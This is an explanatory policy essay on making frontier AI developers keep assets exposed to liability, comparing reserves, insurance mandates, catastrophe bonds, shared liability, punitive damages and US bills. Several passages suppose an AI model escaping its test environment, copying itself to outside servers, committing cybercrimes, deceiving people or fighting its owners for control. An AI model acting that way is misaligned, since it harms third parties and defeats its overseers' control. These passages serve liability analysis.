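# Mandatory retained liability and asset exposure for frontier AI developers

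## The problem: a company cannot lose more than it has

Mandatory retained liability is a proposed rule for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It would require a developer to keep a set amount or share of its assets where victims, a court or a regulator could take it after a disaster. The developer could not insure against losing those assets, pledge them to a lender or pay them out to shareholders. The amount left at risk is the developer's retained exposure. Supporters expect a company with more to lose to spend more on safety and to hurry less. No country has tried such a rule on AI developers, so the evidence for and against it comes from economic theory, laboratory experiments and industries such as banking, oil and nuclear power.

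### External harm and what liability does about it

The case for the rule starts from external harm, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. When a factory leaks waste into a river, for example, the neighbours bear a cost that does not appear in the factory's accounts. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) describes frontier AI in the same terms, because training and deploying these systems creates risks that the developers do not bear, such as a model helping terrorists to build a bioweapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, also classes this as a market failure and adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

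Liability is the usual legal remedy. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to hurt others, and failing to do so is negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of researchers who test a model by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners could plausibly sue the developer for negligence even though they never dealt with it. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it caused even if it was careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, notes that the law already applies strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, and thinks it should do the same for frontier developers. Courts rarely extend strict liability to new activities.

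The threat of paying damages affects a company's decisions before anything has gone wrong. Suppose that a new model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 billion of harm to strangers, and that another $20 million round of testing would halve that chance. With no liability, the developer gains nothing from the testing. If it must pay for all the harm it causes, the testing cuts its expected bill from $100 million to $50 million, so a company interested only in profit will pay for the testing. Economists use the word "care" for anything a firm spends or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe, such as hiring a larger safety team or delaying a release.

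Scholars disagree about how much to rely on this mechanism. Weil would build AI governance around it, because it leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know their systems better than any regulator. Van der Merwe and colleagues would give it a supporting role behind direct regulation. One of their reasons is that a victim must show how a developer's conduct led to a particular injury, which may be hard when a model, a user and several other companies all played a part. This objection also applies to retained exposure, because the risk of losing assets to victims won't deter a developer if no court will find it liable.

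### Where the threat runs out

The calculation above assumed that the developer could pay. A company is legally separate from its shareholders, so if it owes more than it owns, its creditors can take the company's property but generally not the shareholders' houses or savings. Under this rule, called limited liability, someone who paid $1 million for shares can lose only that $1 million. In bankruptcy, a court divides what remains among the company's creditors. Lenders with a claim on particular assets collect from those assets first, and accident victims are usually paid later, along with other unsecured creditors.

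If victims could never collect more than $1 billion from the developer with the risky model, its expected liability would drop from $100 million to $10 million, because $9 billion of any judgment would go unpaid. The extra testing would still cost $20 million but would save the company only $5 million. The company would therefore skip it, even though the testing would reduce the expected harm to other people by $50 million.

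Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages for a harm it has caused. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, identifies two failures. The company takes too few precautions, since its ability to pay caps its liability, and the victims bear whatever it cannot pay. Limited assets also affect which risks a company takes on. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, explains that someone who could pay for all the harm would take up a dangerous activity only if its benefits exceeded the expected harm, but someone with too few assets will take it up too often. For a frontier developer, that decision might be whether to train or release a given model.

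Being judgment-proof is a matter of degree, and even a rich company can be judgment-proof against a large enough harm. A developer with $50 billion within victims' reach has a full incentive to avoid a $1 billion accident, but its incentive to avoid a $6 trillion one is only as strong as if the damage were $50 billion. It also gains nothing from a safeguard that would shrink a $6 trillion disaster to a $60 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. In this sense, as Weil (2026) writes in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, judgments above a company's liquidation value "deter nothing".

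To show how large the gap could be, Weil compares an AI catastrophe with COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The economists Cutler and Summers (2020) reached that figure in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* by adding the value of lost lives, lasting illness and mental distress to lost economic output. The total was about 90 per cent of a year's US gross domestic product. Eighteen months later, *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022), from the think tank IFP, recalculated the cost and again arrived at about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion. The totals match partly by chance, because lost output had turned out far smaller than Cutler and Summers expected, at $1.3 trillion to $2.4 trillion instead of $7.6 trillion, while deaths and mental illness had turned out worse.

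The $16 trillion total overstates what a developer might owe, because courts do not award damages for every kind of loss it includes. But the argument holds even if the figure is much lower. IFP valued the deaths alone at $3.3 trillion to $6.5 trillion. By comparison, Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers (the capital they hold beyond what they expect to pay out) at around $1.1 trillion.

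No realistic rule could therefore make a developer pay in full for a disaster on the scale of the pandemic. A retention rule can raise the limit on what a company stands to lose, but cannot remove it. It does nothing directly about harms that would kill everyone or leave no working courts. Weil replies that better security against model theft, stronger containment during testing and closer monitoring of AI agents reduce both catastrophic harms and those a developer could pay for. If he is right, exposing developers to ordinary losses also gives some protection against extraordinary ones. Weil concedes that the cheapest ways of preventing payable harms might do much less to prevent catastrophes, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. Much of the case for retained exposure depends on how far the two sets of precautions overlap.

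### Customers and strangers

The law has less to do when the person at risk is also the buyer, because safety problems hurt sales. Weil's example is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical goods. The arrangement works despite an apparent conflict of interest, in that manufacturers pay for the tests, because buyers are usually the people the goods might hurt. Customers can also protect themselves by contract. In its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, LawAI would give developers and users wide freedom to divide liability between them, but makes an exception for third parties, who have no contract to negotiate.

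Trout divides AI accidents the same way. If a business buys a coding agent and the agent introduces a bug that crashes its systems, the business is a customer and can demand a refund, negotiate a warranty or switch supplier. But if a model under test copies itself to outside servers and commits a string of cybercrimes, the victims may have bought nothing, so they have no purchase to withhold. The division is imperfect, since customers often cannot judge how safe a product is, and a crash at one company may hurt thousands of people who depend on it.

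Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, argues that frontier AI developers and their customers capture most of the benefit of more capable models, while third parties bear most of the risk. Customers therefore reward capability more than they reward safety for third parties. This makes liability most necessary for harm to third parties, and a developer's shortage of assets most damaging there.

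### Being rich, being reachable, and having to stay that way

A company's wealth can differ greatly from what its victims could collect, so even a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars may not have that much to lose.

Much of what an AI company owns is hard to seize and sell. Trout says that smaller developers' assets are mostly algorithms, brands, know-how and staff. Intangible assets tend to lose much of their value when a company fails, and employees can leave, especially in California, which does not enforce agreements that bar them from joining a competitor. Chips and data centres are easier to sell, but a developer may rent them, hold them in a separate subsidiary or have pledged them to lenders. A high share price gives victims little protection either, because it reflects the profits that investors expect. Reti and Weil (2026) note in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that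 an AI disaster large enough to trigger big payouts would probably make AI shares fall sharply.

Even assets that victims could reach today may be gone by the time a court rules. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, several years and sometimes decades pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment. In the meantime a company can pay dividends, take out secured loans or spend its cash on the next training run, all without intending to cheat anyone. Only a legal duty to keep a stated amount within victims' reach preserves the company's exposure.

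If rich firms have fewer accidents than poor ones, that is some evidence that having more to lose makes a firm more careful. But rich firms also differ from poor ones in their equipment, managers and reputations, and a law requiring firms to keep assets available would change none of those.

### The instruments

Lawmakers have several ways to make a firm, or someone connected with it, stand behind the harm it may do.

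- A minimum asset requirement bars a firm from an activity unless it holds a given amount of assets available to victims.
- A capital requirement obliges a firm to fund a given share of its risks with its owners' money instead of borrowed money, as banks must.
- A bond is money, or a third party's guarantee, that a firm lodges in advance and forfeits if it causes harm or leaves a duty undone, such as sealing an old oil well.
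- Risk retention obliges whoever creates a risky asset, such as a bundle of mortgages, to keep a fixed percentage of it when selling the rest.
- Extra liability for owners lets creditors collect from the shareholders personally, up to a stated amount, once the company's own assets have run out.
- Compulsory insurance bars a firm from an activity unless an insurer has promised to pay for the resulting harm up to a stated sum.

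Minimum assets, capital requirements, cash bonds and risk retention all leave the loss with the firm. A capital requirement sets no money aside for victims and only ensures that the owners' stake absorbs losses before the lenders' does. When a guarantor backs a bond, it pays first and then usually has the right to recover the money from the firm, if the firm has any left. Extra liability extends the loss beyond the company to its shareholders, who may have little influence over how managers run it.

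Compulsory insurance creates moral hazard, because a developer has less reason to take care when an insurer bears the loss. Shavell warned in *The judgment proof problem* (1986) that insurance could make inadequate care worse if insurers could not monitor it well. Insurers can also encourage care by charging careless firms more or refusing to cover them. Weil favours compulsory insurance because an insurer with its own capital at stake has reason to watch the developer closely. Retained exposure relies on the developer's own fear of loss, so, unlike insurance, it does not depend on an outsider's ability to judge the developer's care in advance.

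With the catastrophe bonds that Reti and Weil propose for AI developers, outside investors put up the money, collect a high return from the developer in years without a disaster, and lose their stake if one occurs. This makes the bonds more like insurance than like a bond that the developer forfeits.

### Safety spending and speed

Supporters of retained exposure hope that it will make developers spend more on safety and slow the race between them. The rule might achieve one without the other.

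Friedman treats the shortage of assets and the race between developers as separate causes of underinvestment in safety. The developer that arrives first with a much more capable model may win a disproportionate share of the market, easier access to capital and perhaps geopolitical influence. This creates a contest effect, an incentive to hurry because of the reward for beating rivals. Bengio and colleagues describe how a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Retained exposure changes what a developer loses if its model causes a disaster, but not what it wins by being first or forfeits by coming second.

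Evidence that exposed firms take more precautions would not, by itself, show that they also wait longer to release a model. A developer could respond to exposure by hiring more safety researchers and buying more monitoring while keeping the same release schedule. It could also take precautions that require time, which would make it both more careful and slower. A rule that tied up cash might slow a developer by leaving it less to spend on computing power, without making any particular release safer. Weil is confident in liability but lists race dynamics among the problems that it may not fully capture.

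## What has been proposed for AI developers

Several writers have proposed ways to ensure that money is available to pay for harm that frontier developers might cause. The proposals differ most in who would provide the money. In many of them, an insurer, rival developers or outside investors would bear much of the loss. The proposal closest to retained exposure is a reserve modelled on bank capital. Legislators have focused more on whether victims can sue a developer at all.

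### A reserve modelled on bank capital

After the financial crisis of 2008, an agreement among regulators called Basel III raised the capital requirements for banks, especially on riskier loans. In July 2026 a former investment-bank trader who now researches explainable AI proposed something similar for frontier developers. Each would hold a reserve equal to a percentage of its token revenue, which is what it earns from selling access to its models. (A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which developers usually charge.) The percentage would depend on how capable a model is and how well outsiders can check it:

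- 1 to 3 per cent for a specialised model whose builders can prove that more than 80 per cent of its outputs stay within set limits.
- 5 to 10 per cent for a general model that has passed standard evaluations and outside attempts to make it misbehave.
- 20 to 35 per cent or more for a highly capable model that can act on its own and whose reasoning nobody can verify.

The percentages are only illustrative. Under them, a developer with $50 billion a year of token revenue would hold $10 billion to $17.5 billion in the top tier and $2.5 billion to $5 billion in the middle tier. Moving from the top tier to the middle would therefore free $5 billion to $15 billion.

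The yearly cost would be much smaller, because the developer would still own the reserve and earn interest on it. If shareholders expect a 10 per cent return and safe bonds pay 4 per cent, keeping $10 billion to $17.5 billion in bonds costs them roughly $600 million to $1 billion a year. Qualifying for the middle tier would save $300 million to $900 million of that, so a profit-seeking developer would spend at most that much each year to qualify. The quality of the incentive therefore depends on the quality of the tests that separate the tiers. Under the proposal, independent researchers would produce and check the measurements, because a developer's own safety staff are paid partly in its shares.

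The fear of losing the reserve could also make a developer careful, but the proposal gives more detail on how much a developer should hold than on who could take the money and after what event. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a model used only inside the company earns no token revenue and so would add nothing to the reserve.

One reader objected that banks hold capital because they lend and their failure directly threatens the financial system. AI companies are not lenders, and the people most worried about them fear extinction or lost livelihoods more than financial losses. The proposer agreed that those harms matter more, but replied that money is the part policymakers can control. He considered fining developers for misaligned models instead, but thought they would be unlikely to save for possible fines because idle money lowers shareholders' returns.

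This reply gives a reason why a reserve might be useful but only partly answers the objection. A bank loses money when its borrowers default, so its capital shrinks without anyone suing it, whereas a developer whose AI model injures strangers loses nothing until a court or regulator makes it pay. A bank-style reserve for AI would therefore need a liability rule or a system of fines alongside it.

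### An insurer's money

Weil's compulsory insurance would give insurers a role that other proposals give to private auditors. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay those auditors, who would then have reason to be lenient. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay if it underestimates a risk. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, but would not need to assess models. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model, would reopen the terms.

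Weil limits the insurance requirement to the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital can pay for. The insurer itself could not pay for larger disasters, so it has little reason to reflect them in its premium. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also wants policies to leave part of each loss with the developer, so an insured developer would still retain a small exposure.

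Trout gives more specific amounts in comparing two insurance mandates. A broad and shallow mandate would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover each and would let insurers exclude catastrophes. He expects it to achieve little. He prefers a narrow and deep mandate, which would require only the few frontier developers to carry cover, but each would need $2 billion or more for named catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, but it did not fund his research.

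Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such a policy. Trout concludes from conversations with them that a few might cover up to several hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they did not, it would force insurance companies to cover the risk jointly. Either way, Trout expects a single specialised insurer that could invest in preventing accidents without competitors copying its work.

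Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that the developer owns outright and that insures nobody else. His reasons also count against retained exposure. He argues that using a captive, or holding a minimum amount of assets, would do little to correct founders' overconfidence, the race for market share or the underfunding of safety research that benefits everyone. A captive's money belongs to the same corporate group, so the group gets no independent opinion about its risks.

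The value of that opinion depends on what insurers can learn about a developer. Trout concedes that insurers will struggle to price a particular company's technical risks and may have to rely on crude measures such as the scale of its operations. Crude pricing can still discourage a developer from deploying too widely, but it does little to reward careful engineering. Retained exposure doesn't depend on an insurer's ability to price risk, but it does nothing to correct a developer's own misjudgement.

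An insurance mandate also depends on insurers being willing to sell the required cover. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warned in September that insurers were pulling back from AI, and proposed policies to build up the market. If no insurer will sell the cover, a mandate becomes a ban on frontier development. To avoid that outcome, Trout pairs his mandate with a plan to create an insurer. A rule that developers hold their own assets would not depend on insurers.

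### Rivals' and investors' money

Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one could not. He bases it on state guaranty funds, through which surviving insurance companies pay the customers of one that has failed. If an accident caused $120 billion of damage and the responsible developer could pay only $50 billion, its rivals would split the remaining $70 billion in proportion to the risk each poses, as estimated by a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue. A rival with 40 per cent of the rivals' total risk would owe $28 billion.

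Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another, agreeing on safety practices and sharing tools for controlling AI behaviour. Each would have a financial reason to care whether its competitors were rushing, so he sees the scheme as a remedy for both the race and the shortage of assets. The nuclear industry has a similar arrangement.

Friedman recognises the risk of moral hazard, since a developer might take less care if rivals will pay for its mistakes. The simplest safeguard is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before its rivals contribute. But he worries that bankrupting a developer could send its staff and technology to someone less scrupulous, so he also considers having rivals pay above a fixed threshold, with the responsible firm repaying them over time. The scheme increases the money victims could claim but doesn't set any of it aside, and a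 major AI disaster might reduce the value of every developer at the same time as they had to pay.

Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors instead. Under Reti and Weil's plan, a separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets and release it after a defined disaster. They assume investors would lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year and would demand a yearly payment of 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

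Developers with better scores on an independent safety index would pay less, but at the initial size the saving would be too small to change their behavior much. Even a poor score that doubled a developer's bill would add only $10 million a year, and Reti and Weil say that frontier labs already spend hundreds of millions annually on safety research and compliance. Unless the bonds became far larger, they would do more to compensate victims than to motivate developers.

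AI risk bonds are a related design, aimed at the failures of present-day systems, such as confident false statements. The developer would define in advance the event that causes investors to lose their money. Investors, relying on accredited auditors, would demand a higher return if the definition were vague or too lenient. A regulator would not need to predict every way an AI system might fail, but the developer could choose which of its failures the bond covers.

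### Larger penalties for smaller disasters

Neither insurance nor bonds can cover a catastrophe that costs trillions of dollars. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of such a catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident that they can afford. Courts would award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, when a harm could easily have been much worse.

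Suppose an AI agent escapes during testing and does $200 million of damage, and a court concludes that 1 in 100 such escapes would have caused a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $5 billion, so on Weil's reasoning the court would add about $5 billion in punitive damages to the $200 million. A large developer could pay this, but not $500 billion. If the law also barred the developer from insuring against punitive damages, those damages would work much like retained exposure, and requiring the developer to keep assets available would make the threat of having to pay them more credible.

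The 1 in 100 is difficult to estimate. Courts would have to calculate the chance of an event that has never happened, and experts on each side would probably give very different figures. The method also works only if a smaller accident happens first, so it cannot penalise a developer whose first serious accident is the catastrophe.

The economist Robin Hanson avoids asking for a probability. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, says that he is less worried about this than some people, but wants a policy that would cost little if the risk is low and help a great deal if it is high. He would apply strict liability, require insurance and set damages by a formula:

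D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the amount the developer owes and H is the harm to victims. N is the number of danger signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The AI system might have:

- been improving itself
- acted as an agent
- worked across a wide range of tasks
- deceived people intentionally
- operated under negligent monitoring
- changed its values greatly
- fought its owners for control
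- stolen property.

Lawmakers would choose M, a sum of money that makes even a nearly harmless incident expensive, and F, a number greater than 1.

If M is $100 million and F is 3, an accident that does $50 million of harm with no danger signs costs the developer $150 million. With four signs it costs about $12 billion, and with all eight about $984 billion. The last figure is not far below the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers, so requiring insurance would not make it collectable. If F were 2, the cost with all eight signs would be $38 billion. The result depends heavily on F, which has no obvious right value. But the formula gives developers a clear list of features to avoid, and it would penalise them for dangerous behaviour long before a full catastrophe.

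Among all these designs, the bank-style reserve and Weil's punitive damages depend most directly on the developer's own money.

| Design | Whose money is at stake | What triggers the loss | How the amount is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-style reserve | The developer's | Not settled | 1 to 35 per cent or more of token revenue, by risk tier |
| Compulsory insurance (Weil) | An insurer's, and the developer's share of each loss | Liability for harm | A legal minimum, with premiums based on risk |
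| Catastrophe insurance (Trout) | A mutual's or a group of insurers' | Liability for named catastrophic harms | About $2 billion or more for each developer |
| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | Rival developers' | Damages beyond what one developer can pay | The unpaid amount, divided by riskiness |
| Catastrophe bonds (Reti and Weil) | Investors' | A court award, a measured event or industry-wide losses | What investors will supply, at first up to $500 million |
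| AI risk bonds | Investors' | An event that the developer defines in advance | The developer's offer, at a price the market sets |
| Punitive damages (Weil) | The developer's | An affordable harm that could have been a catastrophe | The expected cost of that catastrophe |
| Foom liability (Hanson) | The developer's and its insurer's | Harm by an AI system | A formula that multiplies damages for each danger sign |

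### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

The most far-reaching liability proposal is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in July 2026. It would make frontier developers strictly liable when an AI model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does more than $1 billion of property damage in a year or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. If one company built on another's model, victims could claim the full amount from either, and the two would settle their shares afterwards.

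The ARCH Act does not require developers to hold assets or carry insurance, so they could still be judgment-proof. The bill also excludes passive investors and lenders. It covers a parent company only if the parent has day-to-day authority over AI development, so an owner that left those decisions to its subsidiary might escape liability.

One clause of the bill might cancel developers' liability insurance by accident. It cancels any contract that makes someone other than a frontier developer indemnify a developer for liability under the Act. Read literally, this could include an insurance policy, since an insurer promises to indemnify the developer, although the bill's findings suggest that the target is contracts with business customers. If the clause did apply to insurance, developers would have to bear the whole loss themselves, with no guarantee that they could pay it.

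Lawyers disagree about whether strict liability is necessary. A one-page summary from the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo responds that negligence law can still push companies to improve testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Another law professor, Anat Lior, adds that courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself, without inspecting the software, such as when a driverless car runs a red light.

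The choice between strict liability and negligence affects how retained exposure would change a developer's incentives. Under strict liability, a developer would gain from any precaution that reduced expected harm by more than it cost. Under negligence, it would keep its retained assets as long as it had met the legal standard. Trout points out that courts usually judge whether a company met this standard by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If every developer tests too little, each might be safe from liability, and even a very large reserve would not make them test more.

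Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make it easier to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over them just as parents can sue over a defective toy, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would allow claims for both negligence and strict liability. It would also prevent developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

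The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released in draft on 7 October 2026, is the proposal most concerned with third parties. It would make it easier for them to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That autumn, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. After winning both houses of Congress in November, Democrats were preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026).

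The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think this approach would work better than new rules. Legal experts told her that existing law might be too weak, and that few precedents show how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and its customer. Until courts or Congress settle this, a developer cannot know how likely it is to lose any assets it retains.

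Other federal proposals rely on oversight. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July, would require large developers to hire licensed auditors. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes the draft and lists testing, outside review and incident reporting, but no requirement to hold assets or buy insurance.

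### Bills that would shield developers

Some proposals would reduce developers' exposure in exchange for safety measures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) covers "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

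A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model and published a transparency report at release. It would lose this protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it had only been negligent. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The Senate extended the committee deadline several times, and on 22 May 2026 it sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

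The thresholds in SB 3444 are close to those in the ARCH Act, but the two bills would have opposite effects on liability above them. The ARCH Act would make a developer pay for killing 100 people even if it had been careful, while SB 3444 would excuse the developer even if it had been careless, provided it had completed the required paperwork. If SB 3444 became law, a retention rule could not work for the harms it covers, because victims would have no claim on the assets.

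California's SB 813 offered a similar exchange. A developer that met the standards of a state-accredited private body would have gained a shield from tort liability. The bill grew out of "private governance", an idea of the policy writer Dean Ball, which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. The bill failed, though Weil expects similar ones to return. He objects that a shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever earns the shield. In 2026 Connecticut enacted a weaker version, a pilot scheme under which certification by one of up to five approved bodies would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

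In Congress, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers from liability only when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. To qualify, developers would have to publish key design specifications, the trade publication PYMNTS reports. The bill is easier to reconcile with retained exposure because a developer could remain liable for harm outside professional use.

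### Choices that an asset rule would have to make

Drafters of a retention rule for AI developers would first have to decide whether to require a fixed sum or a share of revenue. A fixed $2 billion would be 4 per cent of a year's revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but might be more than a start-up could raise. A share of revenue is easier for small companies to afford, but a developer that earns a tenth as much as another would hold a reserve a tenth as large, even if its model were just as dangerous. A rule could combine the two by requiring a minimum sum and a percentage of revenue above it.

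A requirement set as a share of the company's value also depends on how that value is measured. Book value is the figure in the accounts, mainly what the company's assets cost, minus wear and debts. Market value is what investors would pay for the company, including for the profits they hope it will make. For a developer with a book value of $40 billion and a market value of $500 billion, 10 per cent of book value is $4 billion, while 10 per cent of market value is $50 billion, more than the company's entire net assets. A requirement based on market value would also fall after a disaster, when victims needed the money. Under either measure, the rule would also have to specify which assets the developer must hold. Government bonds would keep their value in an AI disaster much better than the developer's own shares or specialised chips.

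A corporate group can limit its losses by placing AI development in a subsidiary with few assets. If the rule applied only to that subsidiary, the parent could give it the required reserve, and the group would lose no more than that after an accident. Applying the rule to the parent would expose more money and give the group's senior managers a reason to pay attention. It could also burden a diversified technology company more than a specialist developer with the same models, especially if the amount were a share of the whole group's revenue. The ARCH Act's test of day-to-day authority is one way to decide which companies the rule covers, but it gives owners a reason to stay out of day-to-day decisions.

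The rule must also specify whether victims are paid before lenders. If the reserve were held in an ordinary bank account, lenders with a claim over the developer's property might take it in a bankruptcy. To prevent this, the developer could place the money in a trust, much as catastrophe bonds keep investors' money in a separate entity. Alternatively, the law could give victims priority over lenders for all of the developer's assets. Lenders would then have more reason to check how safe the developer was, but they would also charge it more for loans.

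Finally, a retention rule has to specify who can draw on the reserve and when. If only victims with a final court judgment could do so, the developer might keep the money for years after an accident, and managers who expected to have left by then would have less to fear. Catastrophe bonds raise the same problem. Paying out after a measurable event is faster than waiting for a court but less accurate, because the bond may pay out for the wrong events. Reti and Weil suggest freezing the money when a defined technical failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability. A retention rule could do the same. It could also let a regulator take part of the reserve for a serious breach of safety duties before anyone was hurt.

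## What economic theory says about care when assets are limited

A retention rule would make a developer safer only if the prospect of losing more money changed its decisions. Economists analyse such decisions with a model that Steven Shavell set out in *The judgment proof problem* and extended in 2005. With a few invented numbers, the model gives a rough idea of how much a developer must have at stake before it benefits from taking a particular precaution.

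### How a firm chooses its care

Suppose that a firm spends x on care and that p(x) is the chance of a disaster. The chance falls as x rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. A disaster does harm H. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × H

Under strict liability, a firm with assets A pays for the harm only up to A. If it is interested only in its own expected costs, it minimises

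x + p(x) × min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. In both cases, the best plan is to keep adding care until the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. When A is less than H, the firm reaches that point too early because it counts only part of the loss. If its assets are a quarter of the harm, it stops when another dollar of care would still spare society $4 of expected harm.

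Many precautions are all-or-nothing. For example, a precaution costing $0.8 billion might cut the chance of a disaster that would do $200 billion of harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. This would reduce expected harm to society by $2 billion, well above the precaution's cost. A developer with $50 billion at stake would decline it, because its own expected loss would fall by only $0.5 billion, but a developer with $100 billion at stake would save $1 billion and accept.

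In this example, the developer takes the precaution once its stake reaches $80 billion. Raising the stake from $50 billion to $75 billion would therefore not change its decision, and neither would raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion. Retained exposure can be smaller than the harm and still lead the developer to take a precaution, as long as it is large enough for that precaution. If the same precaution cost $0.1 billion, a stake of $10 billion would be enough.

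The $80 billion is enough only if the developer expects to pay whenever it causes a disaster. If it expects to escape liability half the time, it needs $160 billion at stake. It must also judge the risk correctly. Founders who wrongly believe that the precaution would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point will decline it even if their company could pay the full $200 billion, because they would expect the precaution to save just $0.2 billion.

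A negligence rule can induce developers to take care with a smaller stake. If courts excuse any developer that took the precaution, taking it removes the developer's entire 2 per cent chance of losing its stake, so the precaution pays for itself at a stake of $40 billion instead of $80 billion. *The judgment proof problem* proves the general result that firms start to take full care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. But a negligence rule requires courts to know which precautions a developer should have taken, which is hard with a new technology.

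### Lenders who collect before victims

If secured lenders rank ahead of victims for $45 billion of the developer's $50 billion, victims can reach only $5 billion, and the precaution saves the developer $50 million. A retention rule that reserves 20 per cent of its assets, or $10 billion, for victims doubles the saving to $100 million. The developer still declines the precaution because it costs $800 million. No percentage would be high enough, because the developer would need at least $80 billion at stake for the precaution to be worthwhile, and it has only $50 billion. Only a rule that required a fixed sum, and so forced the owners to put in new money, could make the precaution worthwhile.

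If the same developer had no debts, victims could already reach the whole $50 billion. A 20 per cent rule would then add nothing at first, although it could stop the developer from paying out or pledging the protected share later. A share rule therefore helps only where lenders or shareholders would otherwise get to the assets first, and even there the protected share may be too small to change a decision.

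The doubling also depends on who supplies the protected money. If the owners repay $5 billion of loans with their own money, they have $10 billion to lose. But if the lenders leave their $45 billion in place, the extra loss falls on them, and they will charge more interest to cover it.

*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) shows that ranking accident victims ahead of lenders can make the owner less careful. In its example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi licence, earns $200 from it and has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $1,000 injury. When the lender ranks ahead of the victim, the loan is safe and carries no interest, so the entrepreneur has $200 to lose in an accident. When the victim ranks first, the lender demands a repayment of $333, so the entrepreneur has only $167 to lose.

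Letting lenders rank first gives owners a reason to borrow more than the business needs and take the cash out. In New York in the 1990s, taxi owners borrowed heavily against licences worth about $275,000 each, and people injured by their cabs often found little left to collect. Che and Spier favour a compromise in which lenders rank ahead of victims up to a limit and behind them for anything more. A protected 20 per cent share for victims is a rule of this kind, with the limit at 80 per cent of the firm's assets.

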